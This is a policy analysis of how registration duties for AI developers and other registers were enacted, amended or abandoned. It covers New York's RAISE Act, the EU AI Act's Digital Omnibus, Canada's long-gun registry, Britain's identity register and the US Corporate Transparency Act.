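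Bores said he wrote the bill because AI companies had not lived up to safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. His original proposal had four parts: a safety plan, an outside review of that plan, protection for employees who raised concerns, and disclosure of major incidents. The safety plan and the disclosures remained. Bores's office dropped the employee protections because it thought existing labour law covered most of the same conduct.

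Hochul objected that the June text lacked "adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She also wanted New York and California to share a benchmark. Tech:NYC, the city's technology trade group, had asked for the same thing, and in its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025) welcomed the alignment as a way to reduce "patchwork policy".

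Other industry groups wanted a veto, among them NetChoice, the Chamber of Progress and the American Innovators Network, which is backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The network signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in 2025, according to state records reported by Transformer, and spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. Its Google advertisements about the Act appeared more than six million times. Alphabet and Meta also concentrated their New York lobbying on bills like the RAISE Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025).

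AI companies were divided over the bill. Bores had shown the largest developers an early draft, and some sent detailed comments. Labour groups, some start-ups and investors, and AI researchers including Geoffrey Hinton supported the bill.

Both camps raised money for Hochul while she was considering the bill. Dayen, executive editor of *The American Prospect*, reported that Tech:NYC and investor Ron Conway, who opposed the bill, held fundraisers for her. Bores held one that raised $250,000, according to Lapowsky. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political group that can spend unlimited sums on elections), also donated to her re-election campaign, the San Francisco Public Press reported. Its funders include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

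The super PAC Leading the Future released an advertisement attacking Bores, who was running for Congress, the same week Hochul sent her rewrite to legislators. One person who had seen the rewrite told Lapowsky that their "gut reaction" was that the super PAC had scared Hochul. Hochul's spokesperson said donations had no effect on government decisions.

The evidence that money changed the law is suggestive but not strong. Hochul's rewrite gave Tech:NYC the Californian model it had publicly requested. However, she rewrites many bills, and Lapowsky's sources said her proposal went further than Tech:NYC wanted. Opponents who wanted a veto did not get one. Hochul also made concessions on deadlines and penalties after the advertisement appeared, which is hard to explain if fear of the super PAC was her main motive.

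Most of the spending came after the terms were agreed in December, so it could not have affected them. Leading the Future spent roughly $8 million against Bores, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*, and he lost the primary in June 2026. WNYC's *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats* reported that groups linked to Anthropic spent millions supporting him. It is unclear whether the spending decided the result. By then, groups favouring AI regulation had spent nearly $28 million on the 2026 elections nationwide and their opponents $22 million, Fortune (2026) reported. This spending may make other legislators more cautious about sponsoring a similar bill.

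### The executive order of December 2025

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025, while Hochul and the legislators were negotiating. The order called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of fifty conflicting state laws and directed federal agencies to challenge laws that obstructed that standard. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the government might also withhold federal funding from states that adopted or enforced such laws.

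An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, because the Constitution gives the president no general power to cancel state laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, which did not change developers' duties under the Act. Bradford Newman, a partner at the law firm Eversheds Sutherland, told Cybersecurity Law Report that a federal challenge to the Act was "almost guaranteed", but none appears to have followed by early December 2026.

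The order could still influence states that have not yet legislated, especially those that rely on the federal money at stake. But New York was already moving towards California's law before Trump signed the order, so the order probably had little influence on the amendment.

### What Congress has considered

Congress can displace state AI laws but has repeatedly declined to do so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Supporters then failed to get a moratorium into the annual defence bill, Dayen reported. In its National Policy Framework for AI, the White House again asked Congress to preempt state laws on subjects including "AI development", according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

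A House draft of June 2026 would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. Its effect on New York would have depended on how courts interpreted "development". New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to file a statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. Under a narrow reading, a company might have been able to train a model in New York without filing, but the company would still have had to file before offering the model to customers there. A broad reading could have barred states from imposing any duty, including registration, on developers because of the models they build.

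Unlike repeal, a temporary bar would have left the register in New York's statutes, and the state could probably have resumed enforcement after three years without a new vote. But companies might have stopped filing and paying in the meantime. If they had, the state would have needed to rebuild its records and find another way to fund the office.

By December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three proposals that would regulate the most advanced AI models without overriding stronger state laws. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes them:

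- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which would let the government block a dangerous model but would not set binding safety standards for developers in general.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model. This is licensing.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some harm done by their models.

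The other two proposals would also let the government block dangerous models, and all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. None has become law. New York could probably keep its register under any of them, in which case developers would answer to two regulators.

New York's Act already lets its new office accept a federal system for reporting incidents if the rules are at least as strict as the state's. A developer that chooses the federal system only has to send New York copies of its reports. An earlier text of the FRONTIER Act, published by the Office of Rep. Trahan, might have been strict enough, at least for stolen models, because it defined unauthorized access to a model's weights as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt. But New York's provision covers only incident reports, so developers would still have to register with the state.

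### One national standard or separate state laws?

Supporters of a national standard argue that a developer releasing the same model across the country should not have to meet fifty sets of rules. New York and California already set different deadlines for reporting the same incident. Newman warned that states would write highly technical rules, shaped by local politics and carrying different penalties. Leading the Future claimed more broadly that such laws would slow American progress and help China win the race for AI leadership.

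The strongest argument for federal preemption is the risk of conflicting state laws, but New York's and California's laws show little conflict so far. A company can meet both states' deadlines by reporting incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. Atleson thought that a developer complying with California's law would be "most of the way there" in New York. Registration adds little paperwork, though the cost could grow if many states set up similar registers and each charged a few developers to fund its own office.

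The sponsors did not oppose a national standard. Bores told Transformer that federal legislation would be best but that "the optimal version is one that exists". Gounardes thought Congress was unlikely to pass anything. A state can act sooner, and it can try out a duty that other legislatures may later copy or avoid. State enforcement also gives the public some protection if federal officials lose interest. If a developer breaks a rule that New York and California share, New York's Attorney General can seek a penalty even if California does nothing.

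States can also align their laws without Congress. Danny Tobey, a partner at DLA Piper, told Cybersecurity Law Report that New York and California might together create a de facto federal standard. That would give companies much of the consistency they want. But Lapowsky pointed out that copying California's law adds little protection, because the largest developers already have to follow it. One of her sources feared that California's law, which its supporters meant as a minimum, would become the most that any state required.

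The argument for preemption is much stronger if Congress replaces the state laws it removes with a federal duty. The House draft's three-year bar might have stopped New York from collecting information about developers even if no federal agency was ready to collect it instead. A federal register with at least the same coverage would resolve the complaint about duplication without leaving that gap. Until Congress creates one, the case for leaving New York's register alone is stronger, because filing is a small burden for large developers and no federal law requires the same information from them.

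## The European Union's proposal to drop a registration duty for AI systems

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed abolishing a registration duty in the EU's AI Act, less than nine months before the duty was due to apply. It covers AI systems for sensitive uses, such as recruitment, that their makers have judged not to be high-risk. The European Parliament and the national governments kept the duty, but in July 2026 they removed two of the nine items companies must file. They also postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk systems, so companies probably won't have to register until December 2027.

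Unlike India's ministries, which withdrew their schemes themselves, the Commission could not withdraw the duty on its own, because the duty is part of an EU law. It can propose an amendment, but the Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, must agree on the text and can change it.

### Registering a system that its provider has exempted

Annex III of the AI Act lists sensitive uses of AI in areas such as education, employment, credit and policing. Article 6 treats systems for these uses as high-risk, so the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) must meet requirements on data quality, human oversight and accuracy, among others.

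Under Article 6(3), a provider can exempt a system that poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must do at least one of the following:

- carry out a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents;
- improve work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a draft;
- detect departures from earlier decisions, such as unusual marks from a teacher, without replacing the human assessment;
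- prepare for an assessment listed in Annex III.

A system that profiles people never qualifies.

The provider decides whether the exemption applies, without needing approval. It must document its assessment before selling the system and show this to national authorities if they ask (Article 6(4)). It must also register itself and the system in an EU database run by the Commission (Article 49(2)). The public can read most entries, but those for policing, migration and border control go in a restricted section.

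A company might exempt the software it sells for shortlisting job applicants because a recruiter makes the final choice. If the software profiles the applicants, the company has broken the rules. An authority can ask for the company's assessment only if it knows the product exists. The database lists the systems that providers have exempted, and Article 80 of the Act directs authorities to use that information when they check for wrongly exempted systems. Journalists and rejected applicants can search the database too.

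The 2025 proposal did not change the separate duty to notify the Commission of the most powerful general-purpose models. Under Article 52, a developer must do so within two weeks of a model passing 10^25 training operations, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model does not pose the large-scale risks that the Act associates with such models, but the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. A company that builds a recruitment tool on its own large model might have to notify the Commission of the model and also register the tool.

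### A saving of €100 per company

The European Commission proposed dropping the registration duty in its Digital Omnibus on AI, a bill that would change many parts of the AI Act at once. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), dated 19 November, would have removed the duty from Articles 6 and 49, along with the list of information to be filed. Providers would still have had to document why they exempted a system and produce that documentation on request. The EU already takes a similar approach to personal data, where it gave up its earlier registers of data processing.

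The Commission estimated that registration would take a company about two and a half hours, or €100 at €40 an hour. It started with 222,750 European companies that use AI and assumed that a third of them also develop it, that a tenth of those developers have high-risk systems, and that a fifth of that group could use the exemption. On these assumptions, 1,485 companies would save a total of €148,500 a year.

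The Commission expected the whole bill to save between €297.2 million and €433.2 million, and dropping the registration duty accounted for at most about 0.05% of that. The estimate for the duty is rough, partly because a company with ten exempt products would have to register each of them. But even at ten times the estimate, registration would cost only about €1.5 million a year across the EU.

Whether the duty was worthwhile depends on more than the small saving from dropping it. The Commission argued that registration was a disproportionate burden for systems that, by the Act's definition, pose no significant risk. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, an article by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the example of systems used only for preparatory tasks. KIBV, a German AI industry association, had called for the deletion and welcomed it (KIBV, 2026).

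There were also practical arguments for deletion. A database full of document sorters and spelling tools could make it harder for officials to find the systems that matter. Providers would also have had to publish a summary of their legal reasoning, which a competitor or a rejected applicant could use against them, so a careful company would probably have paid a lawyer to check it. The Commission's estimate left out this cost, which companies may care about more than the time spent on the form.

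### Objections from privacy authorities and campaigners

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, issued a joint opinion on the bill on 20 January 2026. They advised against dropping the registration duty because doing so would undermine accountability and public trust, according to *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act*, a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing.

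On 11 February the digital rights network EDRi publicized a joint letter from 60 civil society organisations, independent public authorities and individuals. EDRi's *AI Omnibus* (2026) argued that deleting the registration duty could turn the Act into a form of self-regulation, because a provider could avoid registration by claiming that its system was not high-risk. Regulators would then find it harder to identify and monitor risky systems. EDRi also argued that saving €100, the Commission's own figure, would not make a company meaningfully more competitive.

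"Self-regulation" is a little too strong, since authorities could still have investigated a provider and overruled its decision. But without the register, they would have relied much more on complaints, press reports and chance to find systems to investigate. Complaints would have been a poor substitute for the register, because a person whom an AI system has treated unfairly may not know that a company used one.

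Critics also objected that the Commission had not carried out an impact assessment for the bill. The Commission had argued that the amendments were technical and left no real policy options to compare. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, rejected that reasoning for the Commission's digital package as a whole. For registration, at least, the Commission could have compared deletion with the obvious alternative of keeping the duty and shortening the form, which the Council chose within three months.

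### The Council and Parliament restore the duty

Cyprus chaired the Council's negotiations in the first half of 2026. It used comments from the national governments to draft a first compromise for a meeting on 30 January, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council puts brakes on Commission’s ambitions to simplify AI Act*. Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI* reported that governments asked for more changes to the Commission's text in further comments dated 11 February.

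The second compromise text, which the governments received on 18 February, included the registration duty again. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a working document not meant for the public, records 21 governments' responses to that text. Ireland welcomed the return of registration and accepted a simpler form, but noted that companies would no longer have to explain why they had exempted a system or list the countries where it was available. Ireland wanted to keep the list of countries, which it called "important information that needs to appear on the register".

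Sweden wanted to reduce the burden further. It argued that the duty to document the assessment, which the Commission had proposed keeping, was out of proportion to the risk.

Neither country got what it wanted. The note that Cyprus circulated on 6 March about its third compromise, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026), lists no further change to registration. The Parliament also restored the duty in its own position, according to A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Council and the Parliament therefore both already wanted to keep the duty when they began negotiating with the Commission that spring.

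The negotiators reached a deal in early May. The Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June.

### What the final law kept and cut

The final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later. It changes the registration duty in a single line: "in Annex VIII, section B, points 7 and 9 are deleted". Section B lists what a provider must file for a system it has exempted.

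| Information to file (point in section B) | Result |
|---|---|
| Names and contact details of the provider, its authorised representative and anyone filing for it (1 to 3) | Kept |
| Trade name and any other reference that identifies the system (4) | Kept |
| Intended purpose (5) | Kept |
| Condition in Article 6(3) on which the provider relies (6) | Kept |
| Short summary of the grounds for the exemption (7) | Cut |
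| Whether the system is on the market, in service, withdrawn or recalled (8) | Kept |
| Member states where the system is available (9) | Cut |

The legislators did not amend Article 6(4) or Article 49(2), so a provider must still document its assessment and register before putting the system on the market. They also left the list for high-risk systems unchanged, so providers of those systems must still name the countries where the systems are available. Article 49(4), which sets out the shorter entries for police and migration systems, still refers to the deleted point 9.

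Without the summary, an entry shows, for example, that a provider considers its product preparatory, but not why. National authorities can demand the full assessment but the public cannot, so campaigners will find it harder to challenge a weak justification. They can still compare the product's stated purpose with the condition the provider chose, and ask an authority to investigate if the two don't match.

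The missing list of countries also affects authorities. A Portuguese official can see that an exempt recruitment tool exists, but cannot tell from its entry whether employers in Portugal can buy it. In June, EDRi (2026) acknowledged that the campaign had stopped a major rollback, but said the shorter entries would make AI systems hard to track across the EU. EDRi thought legislators should have rejected the whole bill.

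The two cuts save providers little time, because providers must still write the full assessment and most know where they sell their products. But they must also keep their entries up to date, so a provider selling over the internet might have had to revise its list of countries repeatedly. Providers probably benefit more from no longer having to defend their reasoning in public.

### Why the deletion failed

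The Council seems to have influenced the final wording most. In recital 22, part of the law's introductory explanation, the legislators called registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". The Council's second compromise in February already contained that phrase and the plan to shorten the form.

National governments wanted the register because their own authorities will have to find wrongly exempted systems. This is probably the main reason the duty survived, but it does not explain why most governments were willing to lose the list of countries, which Ireland considered important for supervision. They may have wanted to give companies some relief while keeping the register.

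The deletion was also easy for the Commission to give up. If the institutions had not agreed on a text by 2 August 2026, the rules for most high-risk systems would have started to apply before the technical standards were ready. Postponing those rules was worth far more to companies than €148,500 a year, and a long dispute over the registration form could have put the postponement at risk. Finland warned in its comments to the Council that anything complicating the negotiations would push adoption closer to 2 August. Denmark said that extending the deadlines should remain the bill's main objective.

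The campaign's effect is harder to measure. EDRi published the joint letter on the date of the governments' second round of comments, so the letter can hardly have prompted them. The privacy authorities' opinion came ten days before the Council discussed its first compromise, and the Council's reference to "public accountability" resembles their objection. The letter was better timed to influence the Parliament, whose members had until 13 February to submit amendments. It probably strengthened support for the duty there, but the Council might well have insisted on registration anyway.

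### What the postponement means for the database

Besides shortening the form, the same law postponed the high-risk requirements. The Commission had proposed starting them six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, with fixed dates as a final limit. The legislators kept only the fixed dates. The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 49 requires AI systems in such products to be registered only if they also have a use listed in Annex III, so the 2027 date is the relevant one for the database.

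The legislators delayed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter but did not expressly postpone the registration duty in Section 5. That duty, Article 49, has therefore formally applied since 2 August 2026. However, it covers systems that a provider has exempted under Article 6(3), which is in Section 1 and does not yet apply. The most sensible reading is that a provider cannot use the exemption, and so does not have to register under it, until December 2027. The duty to document the assessment is also delayed because it is in Article 6.

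The postponement will leave lasting gaps in the database. A high-risk system on the market before December 2027 will generally be exempt from the new requirements unless its provider significantly changes the design. Copies of the same model sold later will not need registration either. Providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design does not change.

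Older exempt systems will probably be missing as well, because Article 49(2) requires registration before a system goes on the market and has no clear rule for those already on it. The extra sixteen months give providers more time to launch products that may never appear in the database. An authority therefore can't assume that a product missing from the database is on the market unlawfully, since it may predate the requirement.

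The number of entries will also depend on how broadly the Commission interprets the exemption. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* noted that the Commission issued draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems at about the time legislators settled the final text. A narrow interpretation would remove some products from the exemption and subject them to fuller registration and stricter requirements.

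The Commission is also reviewing the combined effect of the EU's digital laws, a review that the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes as the second step of the Commission's simplification programme. The Commission could use the review to once again propose deleting the duty, before any company has had to register an exempt system.

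## Registers repealed or emptied after a change of government

A change of government can end a register that opponents failed to stop in court or by lobbying. New governments repealed Britain's national identity register in 2010 and Canada's national register of rifles and shotguns in 2012, as they had promised voters. In the United States, Donald Trump's administration kept the law behind a register of company owners but exempted about 99.9% of the companies it covered, provisionally in March 2025 and then by a final rule in August 2026. All three governments also decided to destroy records already collected.

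| | Canada's long-gun registry | Britain's National Identity Register | US register of company owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding law | Firearms Act, 1995 | Identity Cards Act, 2006 | Corporate Transparency Act, 2021 |
| Who had to register | Owners of rifles and shotguns | Residents aged 16 or over, in stages | About 33 million companies |
| Size at the end | About 7 million guns | About 15,000 people | About 15 million reports |
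| What ended the duty | Act of Parliament | Act of Parliament | Treasury rules; the statute stands |
| Records | Destroyed, except a copy of Quebec's | Destroyed in February 2011 | Deletion planned by February 2027 |

### Canada's long-gun registry

Canadians had been registering handguns since the 1930s. The Firearms Act of 1995 extended registration to all firearms, including long guns (rifles and shotguns), and made it a crime to possess an unregistered one, according to the Asper Centre's *Quebec (Attorney General) v Canada (Attorney General)*. Parliament passed it six years after a gunman murdered fourteen women at an engineering school in Montreal. Supporters said a register would help police trace guns, check whether a house had weapons before entering it, and take guns from people whom a court had banned from owning them. Owners had until the start of 2003 to register.

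Alberta challenged the Act, arguing that it regulated property, which is a provincial matter. In 2000 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld it as criminal law with a public safety purpose.

Its cost damaged the Canadian Firearms Program more than the lawsuit did. In 1995 the justice department told Parliament that fees would cover all but $2 million of the programme's cost. By 2002 it expected to spend more than $1 billion and collect about $140 million in fees by 2004–05. The $1 billion covered licences for gun owners as well as the registration of their guns. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Costs of Implementing the Canadian Firearms Program* (2002) found that the department had neither adequately explained the increase in cost nor given Parliament enough information to scrutinise the programme.

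The audit was narrow in scope, though opponents treated it as a verdict on the registry itself. In *Opening Statement to the Standing Committee on Public Accounts*, the Auditor General, Sheila Fraser (2003), said that her report had not commented on the merits of gun control. She had not audited the programme's operations either, because they were undergoing major changes. A second audit in 2006 found that the agency in charge reported its activities, such as how many licences it issued, but did not show that they reduced deaths or injuries.

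Compliance is also hard to measure. Owners eventually registered about seven million long guns, but estimates of the total in the country varied too widely to calculate a reliable share. Some owners refused on principle, and several provinces said they would not prosecute people who failed to register.

Hunters, farmers and sport shooters led the opposition to Canada's long-gun registry, through firearms associations and members of Parliament from rural districts. Many felt the government was treating them as suspects. Stephen Harper's Conservatives took up their cause and won office in 2006, but without the majority they needed to repeal the registry. They declared an amnesty for owners who had not registered their long guns and kept renewing it, so the registration requirement went largely unenforced for years, though it remained law. In September 2010 the House of Commons defeated a repeal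 bill by 153 votes to 151.

Canada's Conservatives promised in their 2011 manifesto to abolish the long-gun registry and won a majority, according to I-CONnect's *Cooperative Federalism Divides the Supreme Court of Canada*. Parliament passed the Ending the Long-gun Registry Act in 2012. Owners still needed a licence and still had to register handguns and other restricted firearms.

The national association of police chiefs was among the registry's defenders. By 2009 police were consulting the firearms database more than 10,000 times a day, but that figure overstates how often officers chose to consult it, because police computers ran many of the searches automatically whenever an officer looked up a name or address. Killings with rifles and shotguns had fallen, but the decline began before 1995, and stricter licensing may explain part of the later decline.

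The defenders had a better argument about money. Ending long-gun registration would save only about $1 million to $4 million a year, according to a 2010 evaluation for the national police force. Most of the billion dollars spent on the programme had gone on setting it up, and repeal could not recover it. By 2012 the registry's cost was therefore a weak reason to close it, even if it had been a good reason not to build it.

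### Quebec's fight for the records

Section 29 of the repeal law required officials to destroy all long-gun registration data compiled since 1998 as soon as feasible, according to Administrative Law Matters' *Top court splits 5-4 on gun registry issue*. Quebec wanted to run its own register and asked for the records of guns in the province. When the federal government refused, Quebec sued. It accepted that Parliament could end registration and contested only the destruction of the data.

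According to a summary by Matthew Estabrooks, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, Quebec argued that the real purpose of section 29 was to stop provinces from continuing the registry under their own laws, and that rebuilding it without the data would be prohibitively expensive. Quebec also relied on cooperative federalism, the idea that governments that build something together owe each other some consideration when one of them dismantles it. Provincial officials had helped run the registry and collect its records.

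The Supreme Court of Canada dismissed Quebec's appeal by five votes to four in March 2015. The majority held that the criminal law power that allowed Parliament to create the registry also allowed it to destroy the data, and that cooperative federalism could not limit a power the constitution gives to Parliament. The court's three judges from Quebec and Justice Rosalie Abella dissented and would have struck the clause down (York University, *In a Battle of the Doctrines, Division of Powers Trumps Cooperative Federalism*, 2015).

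Officials had already destroyed the records for the rest of the country in 2012. A copy of Quebec's records survived the ruling because of a separate dispute over an access-to-information request. In 2019, under a Liberal government, Parliament directed officials to give Quebec a copy if it asked. By then the province had been running its own register for more than a year.

### Britain's National Identity Register

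The Labour government presented identity cards as an answer to identity fraud, illegal working, benefit fraud and terrorism. The Identity Cards Act of 2006 created a central database to support the cards. An entry could contain a person's fingerprints, photograph, nationality, and present and past addresses, and a log of each time officials had shared this information with someone else. Anyone on the register who failed to report a change of address risked a penalty of up to £1,000.

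The government planned to enrol people as they applied for passports. After the House of Lords resisted, ministers agreed to let applicants decline the card until 2010, although their details would still go on the register. The government would have needed another Act to make registration compulsory for everyone.

Ministers put the cost of the scheme at more than £5 billion over ten years. Researchers at the London School of Economics estimated in 2005 that it would cost between £10.6 billion and £19.2 billion. The Home Office disputed their assumptions, including how often people would need to replace their cards.

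NO2ID, a campaign founded in 2004, recruited supporters from all parties and set up local groups across the country. It criticised the database more than the card. More than 10,000 people signed an online pledge to refuse to register and to give £10 each to a legal defence fund. In November 2007 the tax authority admitted losing two discs holding the personal details of 25 million people, which made it much harder for ministers to argue that the state would keep a national register safe.

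Early polls showed large majorities in favour of identity cards, but support fell to about half within a few years. The Conservatives, who had wavered at first, came out firmly against the scheme. In February 2007 their home affairs spokesman, David Davis, wrote to the head of the civil service and to potential contractors to warn them that a Conservative government would cancel it. The letters had no legal force, but they gave companies a reason to ask for protection against cancellation and officials a reason not to sign contracts that would be costly to end.

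The government scaled back the scheme before it lost power. In June 2009 the home secretary, Alan Johnson, announced that British citizens would never have to carry or hold an identity card. Volunteers could buy one for £30, starting in Manchester that November, but only about 15,000 people got one.

The Conservatives and Liberal Democrats both promised repeal at the 2010 election and then formed a coalition. Their Identity Documents Act became law on 21 December 2010. It cancelled the cards a month later and required the government to destroy the register within two months. In February 2011 a minister fed some of the register's hard drives into an industrial shredder in front of photographers. The scheme had cost roughly £250 million to £300 million, depending on what is included, and the coalition refused to refund the £30 that volunteers had paid for their cards.

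Labour's evidence for the scheme consisted mostly of estimates. The Home Office said in 2006 that identity fraud cost the country £1.7 billion a year, but critics pointed out that the total included losses a card would not have prevented, such as some payment card fraud. Charles Clarke, home secretary at the time of the London bombings of July 2005, doubted that identity cards would have stopped them. The register never grew large enough to test the remaining claims. The coalition kept the biometric permits for foreign residents, which Labour had introduced under a separate law.

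### The Corporate Transparency Act

Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021 as part of a large defence bill, which became law over Trump's veto. The act was meant to make companies tell the Treasury who really owns and controls them, because criminals can hold money anonymously through shell companies, which exist on paper but do little or no business. Marco Rubio, then a senator and now Trump's secretary of state, was one of its champions, according to CBS News' *Musk said he'd "look into" a corporate disclosure law*.

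The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) set out the detailed rule in *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirements* (2022), which argued that shell and front companies let criminals use the American financial system while hiding their identities. The rule covered companies formed by filing a document with a state, and foreign companies registered to do business in a state. Each had to name everyone who exercised substantial control over it or held at least 25% of it. The Act exempted 23 kinds of organisation, including large operating companies and firms that regulators already supervised, so the rule applied mostly to small businesses.

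Filing began on 1 January 2024, and existing companies had a year to comply. FinCEN estimated the cost in staff time at $21.7 billion for initial reports in the first year and $3.3 billion a year after that. The first-year figure averages about $660 for each of 33 million companies.

Business groups sued in several states, and the duty stopped and started as the courts disagreed:

- On 3 December 2024 a federal judge in Texas blocked the Act nationwide, four weeks before the main deadline.
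- Later that month one panel of the appeals court lifted the order and another restored it three days afterwards, as ABA Banking Journal (2025) records.
- On 7 January 2025 a second Texas judge suspended the rule nationwide in a different case.
- On 23 January the Supreme Court put the first order on hold, and on 18 February the second judge did the same with his own.

FinCEN then set a new deadline of 21 March 2025 for most companies. None of these orders was a final ruling on whether the Act was lawful. But they delayed the deadline until after Trump took office on 20 January, so his officials decided what happened next.

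### How the Treasury emptied the register

On 2 March 2025 the Treasury announced that it would not enforce the Corporate Transparency Act against American citizens or companies. Three and a half weeks later, *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025), an interim final rule from the Treasury's FinCEN bureau, changed the rules to match, with a 60-day comment period. FinCEN said it could not have consulted before the March deadline, and that waiting might have led companies to spend money on reports they would soon not need to file. The Commerce Department took 18 months to move from non-enforcement to a rule change for most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

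The Treasury used a clause in the Act that lets its secretary exempt any "entity or class of entities" after finding that its reports would not serve the public interest and would not be highly useful to law enforcement and national security agencies. The attorney general and the secretary of homeland security must agree in writing. The Treasury secretary made that finding for every company formed in the United States, and the other two agreed. FinCEN then removed domestic companies from its definition of a reporting company. It also used a more general exemption power to let foreign companies leave their American owners out of their reports.

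About 28,000 foreign companies still have to report, according to Aschettino in *FinCEN Permanently Frees U.S. Companies and Persons From CTA Beneficial Ownership Reporting*. That is less than 0.1% of the original number, and about 15,000 of the 28,000 had not filed by the end of 2025. Some commenters warned FinCEN that a foreigner who wants to stay hidden can form an American company instead.

The exemption became permanent on 14 August 2026, three days after the Treasury announced its final rule. Venable's *FinCEN Finalizes a "Permanent" Corporate Transparency Act Rule* quotes the Treasury's admission that it had been "inadequately appreciative of business burden" when it wrote the original rule. But Venable found the word "permanent" curious, because Congress has not repealed the Act. Two Republicans reintroduced a repeal bill in January 2025, but it has not become law. A later administration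 could therefore bring the duty back with a new rule.

It could probably also defend that rule in court. On 16 December 2025 an appeals court upheld the Act in a case brought by a small-business association, reversing a judge in Alabama. According to Mondaq's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality Of Corporate Transparency Act*, the court held that Congress can regulate anonymous business dealings because of their combined effect on interstate commerce, and that a uniform and limited reporting duty is not on its face an unreasonable search. Cranfill Sumner's *The Eleventh Circuit Upholds the CTA, But the Compliance Picture Remains Unsettled* notes that companies can still challenge how the Act applies to them. On 5 October 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the association's appeal.

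The ruling also favors AI registers. A court that accepts a requirement for 33 million companies to name their owners is unlikely to object on the same grounds to a similar requirement for a few AI developers, at least if that requirement is federal.

### What moved the administration?

On 1 March 2025 a conservative comedian asked Elon Musk on X to get the Act scrapped, and Musk replied that he could look into it. The next day, the Treasury announced that it would not enforce the Act. Democrats in Congress suspected that the exchange had triggered the decision. The Treasury did not answer when CBS News asked whether Musk had contacted it.

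The Treasury was already reconsidering the register. On 31 January, Trump had ordered agencies to cut the cost of regulation. On 18 February, FinCEN had announced that it intended to revise the rule and would give priority to reports from the companies that posed the greatest national security risks. The timing is striking, and Musk may have affected how far the Treasury went or when it made its announcement, but the evidence does not show that he did.

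Republicans had complained for years that the Act burdened small firms with too much paperwork and threatened them with heavy penalties. But Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican who had co-sponsored an earlier version of the law, urged the Treasury to withdraw the interim rule. Aschettino reports that FinCEN received 118 comment letters in the public consultation, of which 40 supported the exemptions, 28 opposed them and 50 were neutral.

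### Can an exemption cover almost everyone?

The attorneys general of twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on 27 October 2026 to overturn both rules. The Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Challenges Trump Administration’s Gift to Fraudsters and Tax Cheats* (2026) accuses the administration of making the Act nearly useless. In November the chief prosecutors of two counties, one in Minnesota and one in Arizona, filed a similar case in Washington.

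The Treasury can point out that the exemption clause sets no limit on the size of a "class of entities". It can also say that the three officials named by Congress all agreed. Congress told it to keep the burden on businesses low, and most small companies have nothing to do with crime. Banks must still ask corporate customers about their owners when they open an account, and investigators can subpoena those records.

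Transparency International U.S.'s *TI US Comment on CTA IFR* (2025) replies that the Act expressly requires domestic companies to report, and that its 23 specific exemptions would have been mostly pointless if Congress had expected the Treasury to exempt nearly everyone. Weissinger and McClanahan (2026), in *FinCEN Finalizes Changes to the Corporate Transparency Act*, expect challengers to argue that an agency may not use such a clause to remove the main group a law was meant to cover. They add that judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, following a 2024 Supreme Court decision.

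The states also say that FinCEN did not properly explain why it had abandoned its earlier findings, according to National Law Review's *States Challenge FinCEN's Corporate Transparency Act Exemptions*. That looks like a real flaw in the interim rule. In it, FinCEN acknowledged that the Treasury itself had named the lack of timely ownership information as a key weakness in the country's defences against money laundering, and that it had not been able to estimate the value of the reports it was giving up. But FinCEN had never measured the benefits when it imposed the duty, so the lack of an estimate also weakens the case for the original requirement.

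Defenders of the register argue that investigators need it because they cannot know in advance which companies will matter. Without it, the county prosecutors say, they must subpoena one bank after another to find out who is behind a shell company, and the information they get is often scant or inaccurate. FDD's *Keep the Door Closed to Anonymous Shell Companies* (2025), a comment from a foreign policy think tank, warned of severe weaknesses in the financial system if the exemption became final. These are good reasons to expect the register to help, but they do not show how many cases it solved, and because enforcement was suspended after fourteen months, there was little time to collect that evidence.

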